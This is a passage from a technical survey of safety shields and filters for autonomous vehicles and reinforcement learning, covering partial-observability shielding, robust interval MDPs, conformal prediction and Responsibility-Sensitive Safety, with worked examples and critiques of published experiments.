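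The minimum can also be too low when road users affect each other. If a pedestrian makes the oncoming car stop, the turn becomes safer, but the system also evaluates a scene with that car and no pedestrian, in which the car keeps coming. Bouton and colleagues note that taking the minimum may be too cautious in crowds. Because the minimum can be either too high or too low, the threshold λ no longer has a known relation to the actual risk.

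### What the simulations showed

Bouton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations in five scenarios, all at a T-junction where the ego vehicle starts from rest:

| Scenario | Other road users | Sensing |
|---|---|---|
| a | One car | Noisy |
| b | One car, initially behind an obstacle | Noisy |
| c | One car and one pedestrian | Perfect |
| d | One car that yields if the ego vehicle enters first | Perfect |
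| e | Continuous flow of cars and pedestrians, with obstacles | Noisy |

The noisy scenarios included missed and false detections, as well as errors in position and speed with standard deviations of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s.

In scenarios a and b, a rule-based driver had fewer collisions when it used the belief estimator's five networks than when it relied directly on the sensor readings. In scenario a, the learned driver without a shield was more aggressive than the rule-based driver and had more collisions, even though it also used the networks. The full system had no collisions in scenario b and crossed about as quickly as the others.

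In scenarios c and d with perfect sensing, the rule-based driver did about as well as the full system. It enters the intersection only if it would have enough time even if the other car accelerated as hard as possible, a rule designed to avoid every collision when the sensors are perfect. The policy learned without a shield was the fastest in these scenarios and had the most collisions.

The advantage of learning appeared in scenario e, where both learned policies crossed about twice as fast as the rule-based policy. The speed came from learning, and adding the shield made the learned policy much safer with little loss of speed.

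Only scenario e tests the belief estimator and the decomposition together. Scenarios a, b and d have a single other car, and scenario c has one car and one pedestrian, so the original table covers them all without decomposition. The simulator that generated the networks' training data also produced the traffic in every scenario. The networks' estimates of hidden traffic could be much worse at a real intersection with a different flow of cars.

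### Tracking every possible state

A shield can avoid the errors of averaging by ignoring probabilities. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) track only the belief support, the set of states the agent could be in. After each action, the program lists every state that could follow from any state in the set and removes those that could not have produced the new observation. It needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

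Before training, a solver searches for winning supports. A support is winning if some policy avoids all bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1, even though the agent doesn't know which state in the support is the true one. The shield allows an action only if every support that could result is also winning. In the example with the bus, pulling out leads to a support that includes one state with a car in the first lane and another with a car in the second. No action is safe in both states, so the shield keeps the ego vehicle at the line.

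The method builds on *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), which also proves that every subset of a winning support is winning. Ruling out a possibility therefore never makes a safe situation unsafe. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses winning supports to restrict a planner that computes its actions as it goes.

Carr and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never enters a bad state, as long as their model includes every transition that can occur. Small risks can't accumulate over a crossing, because every allowed action has a risk of exactly zero. To prove that the agent also reaches the goal, they need to know exactly which transitions are possible, and the agent must keep trying every allowed action. The second condition rules out a car that waits forever, but doesn't limit how long the crossing takes.

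The researchers tested the shield in six small grid worlds, with tasks such as evading a robot that the agent can see only at close range. An unshielded learner broke the safety requirement in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and the shielded learner never did. When the researchers switched the shield off suddenly after 1,000 episodes, the learner broke the requirement in an average of 1,867 episodes. Phasing the shield out reduced this to 27. A learner that receives the belief support as an input but has no shield still makes unsafe choices, because the support describes where the learner may be but not where its actions lead.

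The models had between 37 and 5,976 states, and computing a shield took at most 167 seconds. Larger models are difficult because the number of possible supports grows exponentially with the number of states. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the model into parts, compute a shield for each and allow only the actions that every relevant shield allows. For a model with 10,368 states, this reduced the time from 1,510 to 213 seconds. For a model with 49,235 states, computing a single shield for the whole model exceeded the time limit, but computing shields for its parts took 77 minutes. Even this model is about 470 times smaller than the driving model with one car and one pedestrian.

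Combining shields in this way is sound for absolute safety, unlike taking the minimum of several probabilities, because eight risks of zero still add up to zero. But the proof covers only runs in which an allowed action is always available. In the left turn with two cars, one shield lets the ego vehicle pull out because it can then drive on, and the other because it can then stop. Once the ego vehicle is in the near lane, the first shield allows only driving on and the second allows only stopping, so no action is allowed by both. The theorem still holds because no allowed action leads to a collision, but the cars keep moving and could still collide.

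Like the original shields for absolute safety, these can be too strict for an intersection. If a pedestrian in the model can run out from behind any parked van, the car may pass each van only slowly enough that it can always stop in time.

### Detectors with unknown error rates

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use labelled data to estimate how often a detector confuses one state with another, and calculate a confidence interval for each error rate to allow for errors in the estimates. The shield tracks a set of beliefs that contains every belief consistent with those intervals. It allows an action only if the probability that the action is safe is at least β under every belief in the set.

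Their worked example has two states, and fits the hidden crosswalk well. Suppose the probability that the crosswalk is empty lies between 0.4 and 0.6. An empty reading has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if the crosswalk is empty and 0.2 to 0.4 if it isn't. After one such reading, the lowest possible probability of an empty crosswalk is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54$$

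and the highest is 0.87. If driving on is safe only when the crosswalk is empty, a shield with β = 0.6 blocks it, although a single estimate from the middle of the intervals would give about 0.73 and allow it.

The proved bound falls with every step, much like the bound for a threshold on single actions. If an allowed action keeps the agent safe with probability at least γ when the shield is right about the state, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least

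$$(\beta\gamma)^H$$

The confidence in this result depends on the data used to build the intervals. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the bound is only 0.36. In one test, where an aircraft taxied using a camera, the agent avoided failure in 66% to 73% of runs at this setting. A guarantee of 0.9999 over 100 steps would need β = 0.999999. By the rule of three, showing that a single reading is that reliable would require about 3 million test images without an error, though combining several readings could reduce that number.

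In the taxiing test, with the shield at its safest setting, the agent failed in 25.5% of runs and had no allowed action in another 21.5%. With a shield that used a single belief, it failed in 35.5%. The shield of Carr and colleagues blocked almost every run from the start, because it treats a state with a probability of 0.0001 like one with a probability of 0.49. The new method worked for models with 16 and 50 states but was impractical with 82.

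### Driving past a parked truck

A car that brakes only once a pedestrian comes into view often brakes too late. In tests reported in *OnCue* (2026), a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model collided in all 16 cases in which a hidden pedestrian was visible for only 0.5 seconds. When the pedestrian was visible for 1.5 seconds or more, it collided in at most 20% of cases. A car travelling at 8 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² takes 2 seconds to stop, so it has to slow down before a hidden pedestrian comes into view.

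One approach is to plan for every position a hidden road user could have reached. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) both take this approach. However, *Don't double it* (2026) warns that worst-case assumptions can bring a car to a standstill in dense traffic.

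In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) accepted a small risk instead. In the CARLA simulator, they placed a parked truck beside an intersection, with pedestrians stepping out from behind it at random times. For each position and speed of the ego vehicle, they simulated many runs in which it held its speed and braked only once a pedestrian came into view. They estimated the safety probability Ψ as the share of runs with no collision within 10 seconds. Because the pedestrians stay hidden until the vehicle has a line of sight to them, this estimate avoids the main error of QMDP.

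While driving, the controller follows its normal plan as long as Ψ is above 1 − ε, where ε is the risk limit. If Ψ is lower, the controller has to choose an acceleration that raises it fast enough:

$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} \ge 0.2\,\bigl[(1-\varepsilon) - \Psi\bigr]$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the safety probability then stays at or above 1 − ε if it starts there and a suitable acceleration always exists. The bound applies to each 10-second period. A 27-second crossing spans three periods, so its total risk could in principle reach 3ε.

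They compared the controller with one that brakes whenever the estimated risk is above zero, one that always stops at the intersection, and a planner that assumes the worst about hidden pedestrians. Each entry gives the share of safe runs and the average travel time:

| Start and required safety | New controller | Brakes at any risk | Always stops | Worst-case planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m away, 2 m/s (0.90) | 0.98, 26.9 s | 1.00, 55.5 s | 0.96, 34.6 s | 0.94, 38.3 s |
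| 120 m away, 6 m/s (0.95) | 0.98, 23.5 s | 0.98, 31.4 s | 0.96, 28.8 s | 0.90, 29.2 s |
| 60 m away, 2 m/s (0.90) | 1.00, 11.2 s | 0.98, 22.6 s | 0.98, 25.3 s | 0.82, 27.5 s |

The new controller was the fastest of the four in every setting, and in two of them it took about half as long as the controller that brakes at any risk. TransFuser, a driving network trained on expert demonstrations, was safe in only 53% to 80% of runs. The worst-case planner should have avoided every collision but did not, because its model of the car's own movement was slightly inaccurate.

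These results come from only 50 runs per setting. One collision in 50 runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 9% on the risk, so the tests barely confirm a safety probability of 0.90 and can't confirm 0.95. The required safety levels are also far too low for a left turn, since a risk limit of 0.05 is 500 times the limit of 0.0001 used in the original experiments.

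## Learning how traffic behaves from data

Bouton and colleagues took their transition probabilities from hand-written assumptions about other road users. The natural alternative is to count what real drivers do, but estimates from a finite number of observations have errors that the shield's proof doesn't account for. Suppose a camera at an intersection records 1,000 cars pulling out in front of oncoming traffic. The oncoming driver brakes in 940 cases, holds speed in 60 and never accelerates. A shield that uses these shares as probabilities treats acceleration as impossible. But if one driver in 1,000 accelerates, there is a 37% chance of seeing no acceleration in 1,000 observations.

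Researchers account for this error in the guarantee in two ways. Some put bounds on each transition probability and make the shield assume the worst values within those bounds. Others bound how far road users stray from their predicted paths.

### Probabilities known only within bounds

An interval MDP gives the probability of each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. It is a common kind of robust MDP, in which each state and action has a set of possible distributions over the next state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe a robust MDP as a game in which the agent chooses the actions and an adversary chooses the distributions from these sets. A policy is safe if it meets the requirement whatever the adversary chooses.

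The bounds come from counts. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which misses the true probability with a chance of at most τ. For an outcome that never occurred in N observations, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound u solves

$$(1-u)^N = \tau/2$$

so u is approximately ln(2/τ)/N. With τ = 0.05 and N = 1,000, that is 0.0037. For the oncoming drivers, the intervals are:

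| Driver's reaction | Times observed | 95% interval | Worst case | Collision risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 940 | 0.923 to 0.954 | 0.923 | 0 |
| Holds speed | 60 | 0.046 to 0.077 | 0.0733 | 0.0002 |
| Accelerates | 0 | 0 to 0.0037 | 0.0037 | 0.05 |

The values in the last column are invented for the example. To find the worst case, the program first sets each reaction's probability to its lower bound. These add up to 0.969, and the program assigns the remaining 0.031 to the most dangerous reactions first, up to their upper bounds. The risk of pulling out is then about 0.0002, twice the limit of 0.0001, so the shield blocks the action. A shield that used the observed shares would calculate a risk of 0.000012 and allow it. With 10,000 observations in the same proportions, the worst-case risk falls to about 0.00003 and both shields allow the action.

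Value iteration repeats this calculation for every state and action. If β(s) is the lowest risk that the agent can achieve from state s against the worst probabilities, then

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s')$$

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of permitted distributions and β is 1 in a collision state. The robust shield then uses the risk budgets described earlier, except that the average of the new budgets must stay within the current one under the worst permitted probabilities.

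This worst case is often harsher than any real traffic because the adversary can choose again at every step. The same oncoming driver can be timid when that makes a collision more likely and aggressive a moment later. If the real uncertainty is how many drivers in a town are aggressive, one number would describe it for all states, but separate intervals for each state can't represent that shared value.

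### What the confidence level covers

A guarantee from a learned model contains two probabilities, as in "with 99% confidence, the risk is at most 0.01%". The 0.01% is the limit on the risk during one turn in traffic. The 99% means that if researchers collected the data many times, at least 99% of the data sets would give intervals that contain all the true probabilities. For the other data sets, the guarantee does not limit the risk. An unlucky data set would affect every car that uses the shield, on every turn, so 99% confidence is low for a fleet.

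Higher confidence requires relatively little extra data, because the bound depends on τ only through its logarithm. Bouton and colleagues' model with one other car has 161,772 states and four actions, or about 647,000 state-action combinations. With three possible reactions in each, it needs 1.9 million intervals, which must all hold at once. Dividing a total error of 1% among them raises the upper bound for an unseen reaction from 3.7/N to about 20/N. Going from 99% confidence to 99.9999% then takes less than 50% more data.

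To bring the upper bound on the probability of an unseen reaction below 0.0001, this model needs about 200,000 observations of every combination of state and action. There are so many combinations that the total is nearly 130 billion. A designer can reduce that total by assuming, for example, that drivers react only to the time to collision, so that many states share the same probabilities, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption too.

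Counts also can't show that an outcome is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions exist, or that every existing transition has at least some known probability p_min. In the second case, they accept the list of observed outcomes as complete once the lower bounds on their probabilities add up to more than 1 − p_min. When p_min is small, this test needs far more observations than necessary. With two equally likely outcomes and a p_min of 0.0001, it takes about 380 million observations at 95% confidence per interval, while 30,000 would be enough by the rule of three.

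### Shields built from samples

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the robust shield on the data-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, using two versions of each. None of these tasks involves traffic. They sampled every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times, built the intervals with an overall confidence of 95%, and trained a learner under the resulting shield. For comparison, they built shields from the observed shares alone and from the true probabilities.

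The robust shields met the required safety probability at every sample size where they could be built. With few samples, the intervals in one version of Pac-Man were so wide that no shield could satisfy the requirement. With shields based on observed shares, the learner often earned high rewards, but these shields frequently fell short of the requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. With more data, the robust shields allowed more actions, and the learner's return came close to its return with the true probabilities.

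The safety figures are rough because each evaluation used three repetitions of 15 episodes. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, they would only show that the risk is below about 6%, while one of the grid-world requirements allows 1%. The test runs are consistent with the proof but add little support for it. They can show that ignoring the error in the counts causes violations, because such violations were common.

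The method also needs a simulator that can start in any state. The safety model for Pac-Man leaves out the coins and has only 4,624 states, but 20,000 samples per state still come to 92 million for each action. Researchers cannot stage 20,000 near misses at the same distance and speed on a real road. They can sample from a traffic simulator, but the intervals then contain the simulator's probabilities, which may differ from those on the road.

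In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the learner collects its own data while it trains, starting each episode from the same state. The program counts how often each outcome follows each action and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. It needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

A cautious shield can then block the exploration needed to improve it. At first, every interval is wide, so nearly every action looks dangerous. If the shield blocks an action because too little is known about it, the learner never tries it and the interval stays wide. The researchers solve this by letting the learner choose at random among all actions, including blocked ones, in 5% of its steps. For a car, that would mean about three random accelerations or brakings in a turn of 60 steps, which is acceptable only in a simulator.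 They also tested optimistic shields, which assume the best probabilities within the intervals and so allow more exploration.

Their five environments have between 202 and 2,000 states. The closest to traffic is an aircraft that must avoid another aircraft crossing its path, and the one named "crossroads" is a choice between two routes with no other vehicles. The standard version used a robust shield that should keep the risk over the next 100 steps below 5%. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the final policies had an unsafe episode with these probabilities:

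| Environment | Shield rebuilt every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 12.9% | 8.3% |
| Antlion (passing a predator) | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gravity (flying near a gravity well) | 0.0% | 3.9% |

The aircraft exceeded the limit even with the slower schedule. The researchers explain that the learner found a mediocre route early and visited it often, so the intervals for that route became narrow. The shield then rated this route safer than better ones that the learner had hardly tried, and kept the aircraft on it. Assuming the worst within the bounds therefore did not always produce the safest policy. With shields that used single estimates, the learner hardly left the starting area in the antlion environment.

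The 5% limit has no proof behind it here. As noted earlier, the shield ignores past risk, and the standard intervals adjust quickly to new data but have no confidence level. The researchers also tested intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which do have one. Their half-width is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}$$

and they sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. For rare events they are a poor choice. Even for a single interval with τ = 0.05, a half-width of 0.0001 takes 184 million observations, while the Clopper-Pearson bound for an event that never occurred reaches 0.0001 after 37,000.

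### Bounds on predicted movements

Conformal prediction works with any program that predicts where road users will go, and does not need transition probabilities. It measures the program's error in each of n calibration cases, which are recorded cases that the program did not learn from. The error could be the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions after two seconds. The goal is to find a radius around the next prediction that contains the pedestrian's actual position with probability at least 1 − α.

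The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that all orders in which they could have occurred are equally likely. Independent observations of the same traffic satisfy this. If one sorts all n + 1 errors by size, the new error is then equally likely to be in any position. It is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), and in that case it is no larger than the kth smallest calibration error. Using that error as the radius therefore gives the required probability if k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α. The smallest such k is

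$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.01, k is 990, so the radius is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 metres and the car must stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian, it plans to stay 2.2 metres from the predicted position.

For α = 0.0001, the rule needs at least 9,999 cases, and with exactly that many, the radius is the largest error. With fewer, k would be n + 1, but there are only n calibration errors, so no finite radius has the guarantee.

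The probability 1 − α is also an average over the calibration sets that one might have collected. As Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) point out in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, the true probability for a particular set may be higher or lower, and it varies between sets according to a Beta distribution. With 9,999 cases and α = 0.0001, there is a 37% chance that the radius's true failure rate exceeds 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that it does not, one needs about 30,000 cases, as under the rule of three.

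### Correcting a learned policy

A filter can use such a bound to correct a policy that has finished training. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the one in front. In the paper's simulation, the required gap is 3 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. Every 0.1 seconds, the filter predicts the next gap from the policy's chosen acceleration, for all eight combinations of two car masses, two road gradients and two strengths of engine and brakes. If any predicted gap is too small, the filter substitutes the nearest acceleration that keeps the gap large enough in all eight cases.

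The conformal part adds a safety margin to the required gap. Zhou and colleagues set this margin from the prediction errors in 500 recorded steps, with α = 0.1. When they added it to an otherwise identical filter, the car kept the required gap throughout 2,102 of 2,400 simulated drives, up from 1,993. The margin therefore caused the improvement, but the proof does not account for the size of the improvement. To guarantee a safe gap whenever the prediction error is within its bound, the margin must be about 1.8 times their default.

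Their bound also covers only one step. A drive lasts up to 500 steps, and at an error rate of 10% per step, about 50 predictions in a drive of that length would fall outside the bound. Dividing a total error of 0.0001 equally among the 60 steps of a turn would require 599,999 calibration cases. It is better to treat a whole trajectory as one case and use its largest error at any step. The rule then needs only 9,999 trajectories, and a new trajectory stays within the radius at every step with probability at least 0.9999. However, one radius must fit all steps. Predictions are usually worst at the end of the turn, so the car keeps an unnecessarily large distance at the beginning.

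Some of this caution is avoidable. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) describes a method that separates rare inference failures from errors of the filter itself. In a simulated encounter between a vehicle and a pedestrian, the method certified a filter that intervened less often than one based on standard conformal prediction.

### Safe on average or safe in this situation

A bound that holds for 99% of road users may fail often for some of them. Suppose 90% of oncoming drivers go straight and 10% turn without signalling. If the prediction is always within the radius for drivers who go straight but falls outside it for 10% of those who turn, the bound fails for 1% of drivers overall. But when the ego vehicle meets a turning driver, the bound has a 10% chance of failing, and this may be when the vehicle needs it.

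Calibrating each group separately solves this problem if the groups are known in advance. The car doesn't have to know which group a driver belongs to, because it can keep clear of both predicted paths. But each group needs its own calibration cases, so an error rate of 0.0001 for turning drivers requires data from at least 9,999 of them.

Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured the difference this makes. Their monitor checks each planned trajectory in the CARLA simulator before the car follows it. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, receives a camera image with the trajectory drawn on it and estimates whether the car will collide within 2.5 seconds. The researchers then calibrated the threshold for an alarm, with the aim of catching 90% of the trajectories that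 lead to a collision. They also gave more weight to calibration scenes that resembled the current one. With the model Qwen3-VL-8B, the results on 15,321 images from new scenarios were:

| Method | Collision trajectories caught | False alarms on safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| One threshold for safe and unsafe cases, adjusted to the scene | 70.9% | 15.4% |
| Separate thresholds, same for all scenes | 77.5% | 27.7% |
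| Separate thresholds, adjusted to the scene | 89.6% | 51.8% |

Only the last method came close to 90%, and it raised an alarm for half of the safe trajectories. A car that braked at every alarm would hardly get through an intersection. The false alarms are this frequent because the underlying model doesn't separate safe from unsafe trajectories well enough. Calibration can only shift the errors between missed collisions and false alarms.

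The experiment also has fewer independent cases than the data set's 40,455 images suggest, because they all come from 90 drives and images taken moments apart are nearly identical. The test scenarios differed from those used for calibration, and Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the exchangeability assumption may not hold.

Adjusting the threshold to similar scenes improves the results but doesn't guarantee 90% in each scene. Marques and colleagues note that finite data can't provide such a guarantee without further assumptions. No two traffic situations are exactly alike, so the calibration data has no cases of the car's current situation. One has to assume that similar scenes have similar errors, but a child behind a parked van can make two otherwise similar scenes very different.

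### When the car changes the traffic

A filter can invalidate its own calibration by steering the car into new situations. Tabbara and colleagues found signs of this in a highway simulation where the ego vehicle overtakes a slower car while an oncoming vehicle approaches. They trained a collision-avoidance policy together with an estimate of how safe that policy is in each state. They used conformal prediction to correct the estimate, which tended to be too optimistic, and the collision-avoidance policy took over whenever the corrected estimate was too low.

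Without a filter, 46% of 50 runs ended in a collision or off the road. With five separately trained filters, the rate ranged from 2% to 22%. The most cautious filter, which had the largest correction, had the highest rate. The researchers attribute this to it handing over control very early, when the car was still far from danger, in states that the safe policy had rarely seen in training. Lowering α, which should make the filter safer, did not consistently reduce violations, although 50 runs are too few to show a small trend. To address these problems, the researchers keep the final policy fixed and check it again on complete new runs.

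Other road users make the problem worse because they react to the ego vehicle. Suppose researchers calibrate a pedestrian predictor while the ego vehicle always waits at the line. The errors are small, so the vehicle can plan with a small radius around each predicted position and drive closer to the crosswalk. Pedestrians now hesitate or step back, behaviour absent from the earlier data, and the errors grow. The old and new cases are no longer exchangeable. Collecting new data doesn't solve this, because the new errors change the radius, which changes the policy and therefore the pedestrians' behaviour again.

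Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by changing the policy in small steps. They start with a radius r₀ so large that the first policy is known to be safe. In each round j, they drive with the current policy, record the largest prediction error of each run, and use the conformal rule to find the radius q_j that would have been enough. The next radius must be larger than q_j, because the next policy will change people's behaviour. If a change in the radius changes people's movements by at most κ times as much, it is sufficient that

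$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|$$

When q_j is smaller than r_j, the solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa\,r_j}{1+\kappa}$$

For example, let κ be 0.25 and the first radius 2 metres. If the data show that 0.8 metres would have been enough, the next radius is 1.04 metres. If the next round gives 0.78 metres, the radius after that is 0.83 metres. The car gets closer to the pedestrians each time, but never by more than the data and the assumed limit on the pedestrians' reactions allow.

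The researchers tested this in a simulation with a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, deliberately using a predictor that ignores this reaction. With 1,000 runs per round, the pedestrian stayed within the radius in at least the required 90% of runs in every round, and the radius settled at about 0.78. When they recalibrated each round without allowing for the next change of policy, the share dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius stopped changing. It also fell to nearly zero when they calibrated only once. A second test, with six small drones, provides less evidence about safety because all the methods avoided every collision. That test also used κ = 0.6, although the proof that the radius settles requires κ below 1/3.

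The simulation shows that the problem is real and that the correction works when its assumptions hold. At an intersection, the weakest assumption is the limit on people's reactions, which requires that a small change in the ego vehicle's movement cause only a small change in theirs. But a driver who is deciding whether to go first may go if the ego vehicle arrives at 5 m/s and wait if it arrives at 6 m/s, and two seconds later the driver's position differs by many metres. The value of κ would then be so large that the method allows almost no progress. The researchers suggest estimating people's sensitivity from data, but their proof requires a limit that always holds.

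The plan is also a fixed sequence of controls for the whole run, so the car doesn't respond to what the pedestrian does on the way. And the amount of data grows quickly at low risks. To guarantee each round with confidence 1 − δ, the researchers replace α in the conformal rule with

$$\bar{\alpha} = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

which must be positive. For α = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, this takes 150 million runs in every round. The Beta distribution would reduce the number to about 30,000, but that is still a lot for a policy that changes many times during training. Each round also has its own 5% chance of a bad data set, so after 20 rounds these chances can add up to 100%. A smaller δ would solve this at little cost.

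### Adjusting the margin while driving

Adaptive conformal inference gives up the exchangeability assumption and corrects the margin after each error. The program keeps a working error rate α_t, which determines the current margin, and updates it at every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here e_t is 1 if the last prediction was outside its bound and 0 otherwise. With a target α of 0.01 and a step size γ of 0.05, an error lowers α_t by 0.0495, which widens the margin, and each correct prediction raises it by 0.0005. It takes 99 correct predictions to make up for one error, so the long-run error rate has to be 1%. Adding up the updates over T steps shows this exactly:

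$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The margin becomes unlimited when α_t falls below 0 and disappears when α_t rises above 1. These two rules keep α_t within a fixed range, so the last term shrinks towards zero no matter how the traffic behaves or reacts to the car.

The guarantee concerns an average over time, which makes it less suited to interaction than it sounds. A car that spends 1% of its time turning left across traffic could misjudge every moment of every turn and still meet a target error rate of 1%. The average also takes a long time to settle when the target is low. With α = 0.0001 and γ = 0.05, the formula allows twice the target rate until about 210,000 steps have passed, or 29 hours of driving at two steps per second. The margin widens only after an error, which is too late if the error caused a collision.

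Two papers from 2026 build on this rule. In one of them, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use it to decide when a learned safe policy should take over from the normal one. They call the guarantee soft because it limits how often the safety estimate is too optimistic but does not show that the safe policy avoids collisions. They report fewer violations than with a fixed threshold in two simulated navigation tasks without traffic.

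The ordinary rule also treats a near miss and a serious crash alike. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) replace e_t with e_t(1 + βc), where c is the severity of the violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is a weight that the designer chooses, so more severe violations widen the margin more. They prove that the long-run frequency of violations is at most α and their average severity per step is at most α/β, provided that the controller always has an action that satisfies the current margin. In a standard test where an underpowered car must climb a hill, with α = 0.1, the share of steps with a violation fell from 5.98% to 1.53%. All four of their tests were control problems without traffic.

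Zhou and colleagues compared an adaptive margin with simpler filters in their car-following simulation. No filter had a collision, so the results count the drives in which the car always kept the required gap:

| Filter | Successful drives out of 2,400 |
|---|---|
| One assumed version of the car, no conformal margin | 1,785 |
| Eight versions, fixed conformal margin | 2,133 |
| Adaptive conformal margin and selection of versions | 2,262 |
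| Eight versions, larger fixed margin | 2,287 |
| Eight versions, limit on how fast the spare gap may shrink | 2,375 |

The adaptive filter did much better than the one that assumed a single version of the car, but a larger fixed margin did slightly better than both. In a separate test with 180 drives, a fixed margin chosen on other data succeeded in 162 and the adaptive one in 158, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their results show no general advantage for adjusting the margin online. The most successful filter used no calibration data and allowed the spare gap to shrink by at most a fifth per step under the least favourable of the eight versions of the car.

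## Filters that assume the worst case

The best filter in the car-following test of Zhou and colleagues planned for the worst case instead of using probabilities. Researchers have built filters for traffic on the same principle. These filters allow an action only if the ego vehicle will still have a safe way out afterwards, whatever other road users do within stated limits.

No such filter can rule out every crash. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) describe a car on a busy highway with other cars on all sides. If one of them swerves into it, the car in the middle may have nowhere to go, and it can avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot. A designer therefore has to decide which actions to assume other road users won't take.

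### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye turned the legal duty to take reasonable care into a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car that obeys them should never cause an accident, and if all road users obeyed them, there would be no accidents.

The simplest rule sets the distance to the car in front. That car may brake at up to b_max without warning. The car behind needs a response time ρ, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a, and then brakes at b_min or harder. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe distance is

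$$d_{\min} = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The distance is then

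$$7.5 + 0.25 + 32 - 14.06 \approx 25.7 \text{ metres}$$

The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², 9.7 metres are enough. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 28.5 metres, and at 25.7 metres it may crash even though it followed the rule. Assuming the front car could stop instantly would cover every case but require almost 40 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what one driver may expect of another.

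When the distance becomes too short, the rear car must carry out what RSS calls the proper response. After the response time, it must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs that such rules prevent collisions between two cars in one lane. However, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that this braking may reduce comfort and increase fuel use.

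When several cars are nearby, the ego vehicle calculates the highest acceleration allowed with respect to each one and obeys the lowest limit. In the earlier example of a left turn with two cars, separate shields could leave no allowed action because one required driving on and the other required stopping. The basic RSS rules never require a car to accelerate, so they can't conflict in this way.

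#### Right of way and hidden road users

At an intersection, a car without priority is safe if it can stop before it reaches the other car's path. It may also go first if the car with priority can stop in time. With the numbers above, an oncoming car at 15 m/s needs 39.75 metres to stop in the worst case, so the ego vehicle may turn left if that car is more than about 40 metres away. Under RSS, a turn is also acceptable if the two cars can't be at the same point at the same time.

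Once the ego vehicle has pulled out at a safe distance, the oncoming driver must brake despite having priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sum this up as "right of way is given, not taken", and apply it to traffic lights too, so a driver with a green light must brake for a car stuck in the intersection. If the oncoming driver fails to brake, the ego vehicle must try to get out of the way unless that would cause another accident. If the two cars still collide, the oncoming driver is responsible, and the ego vehicle has kept to the rules.

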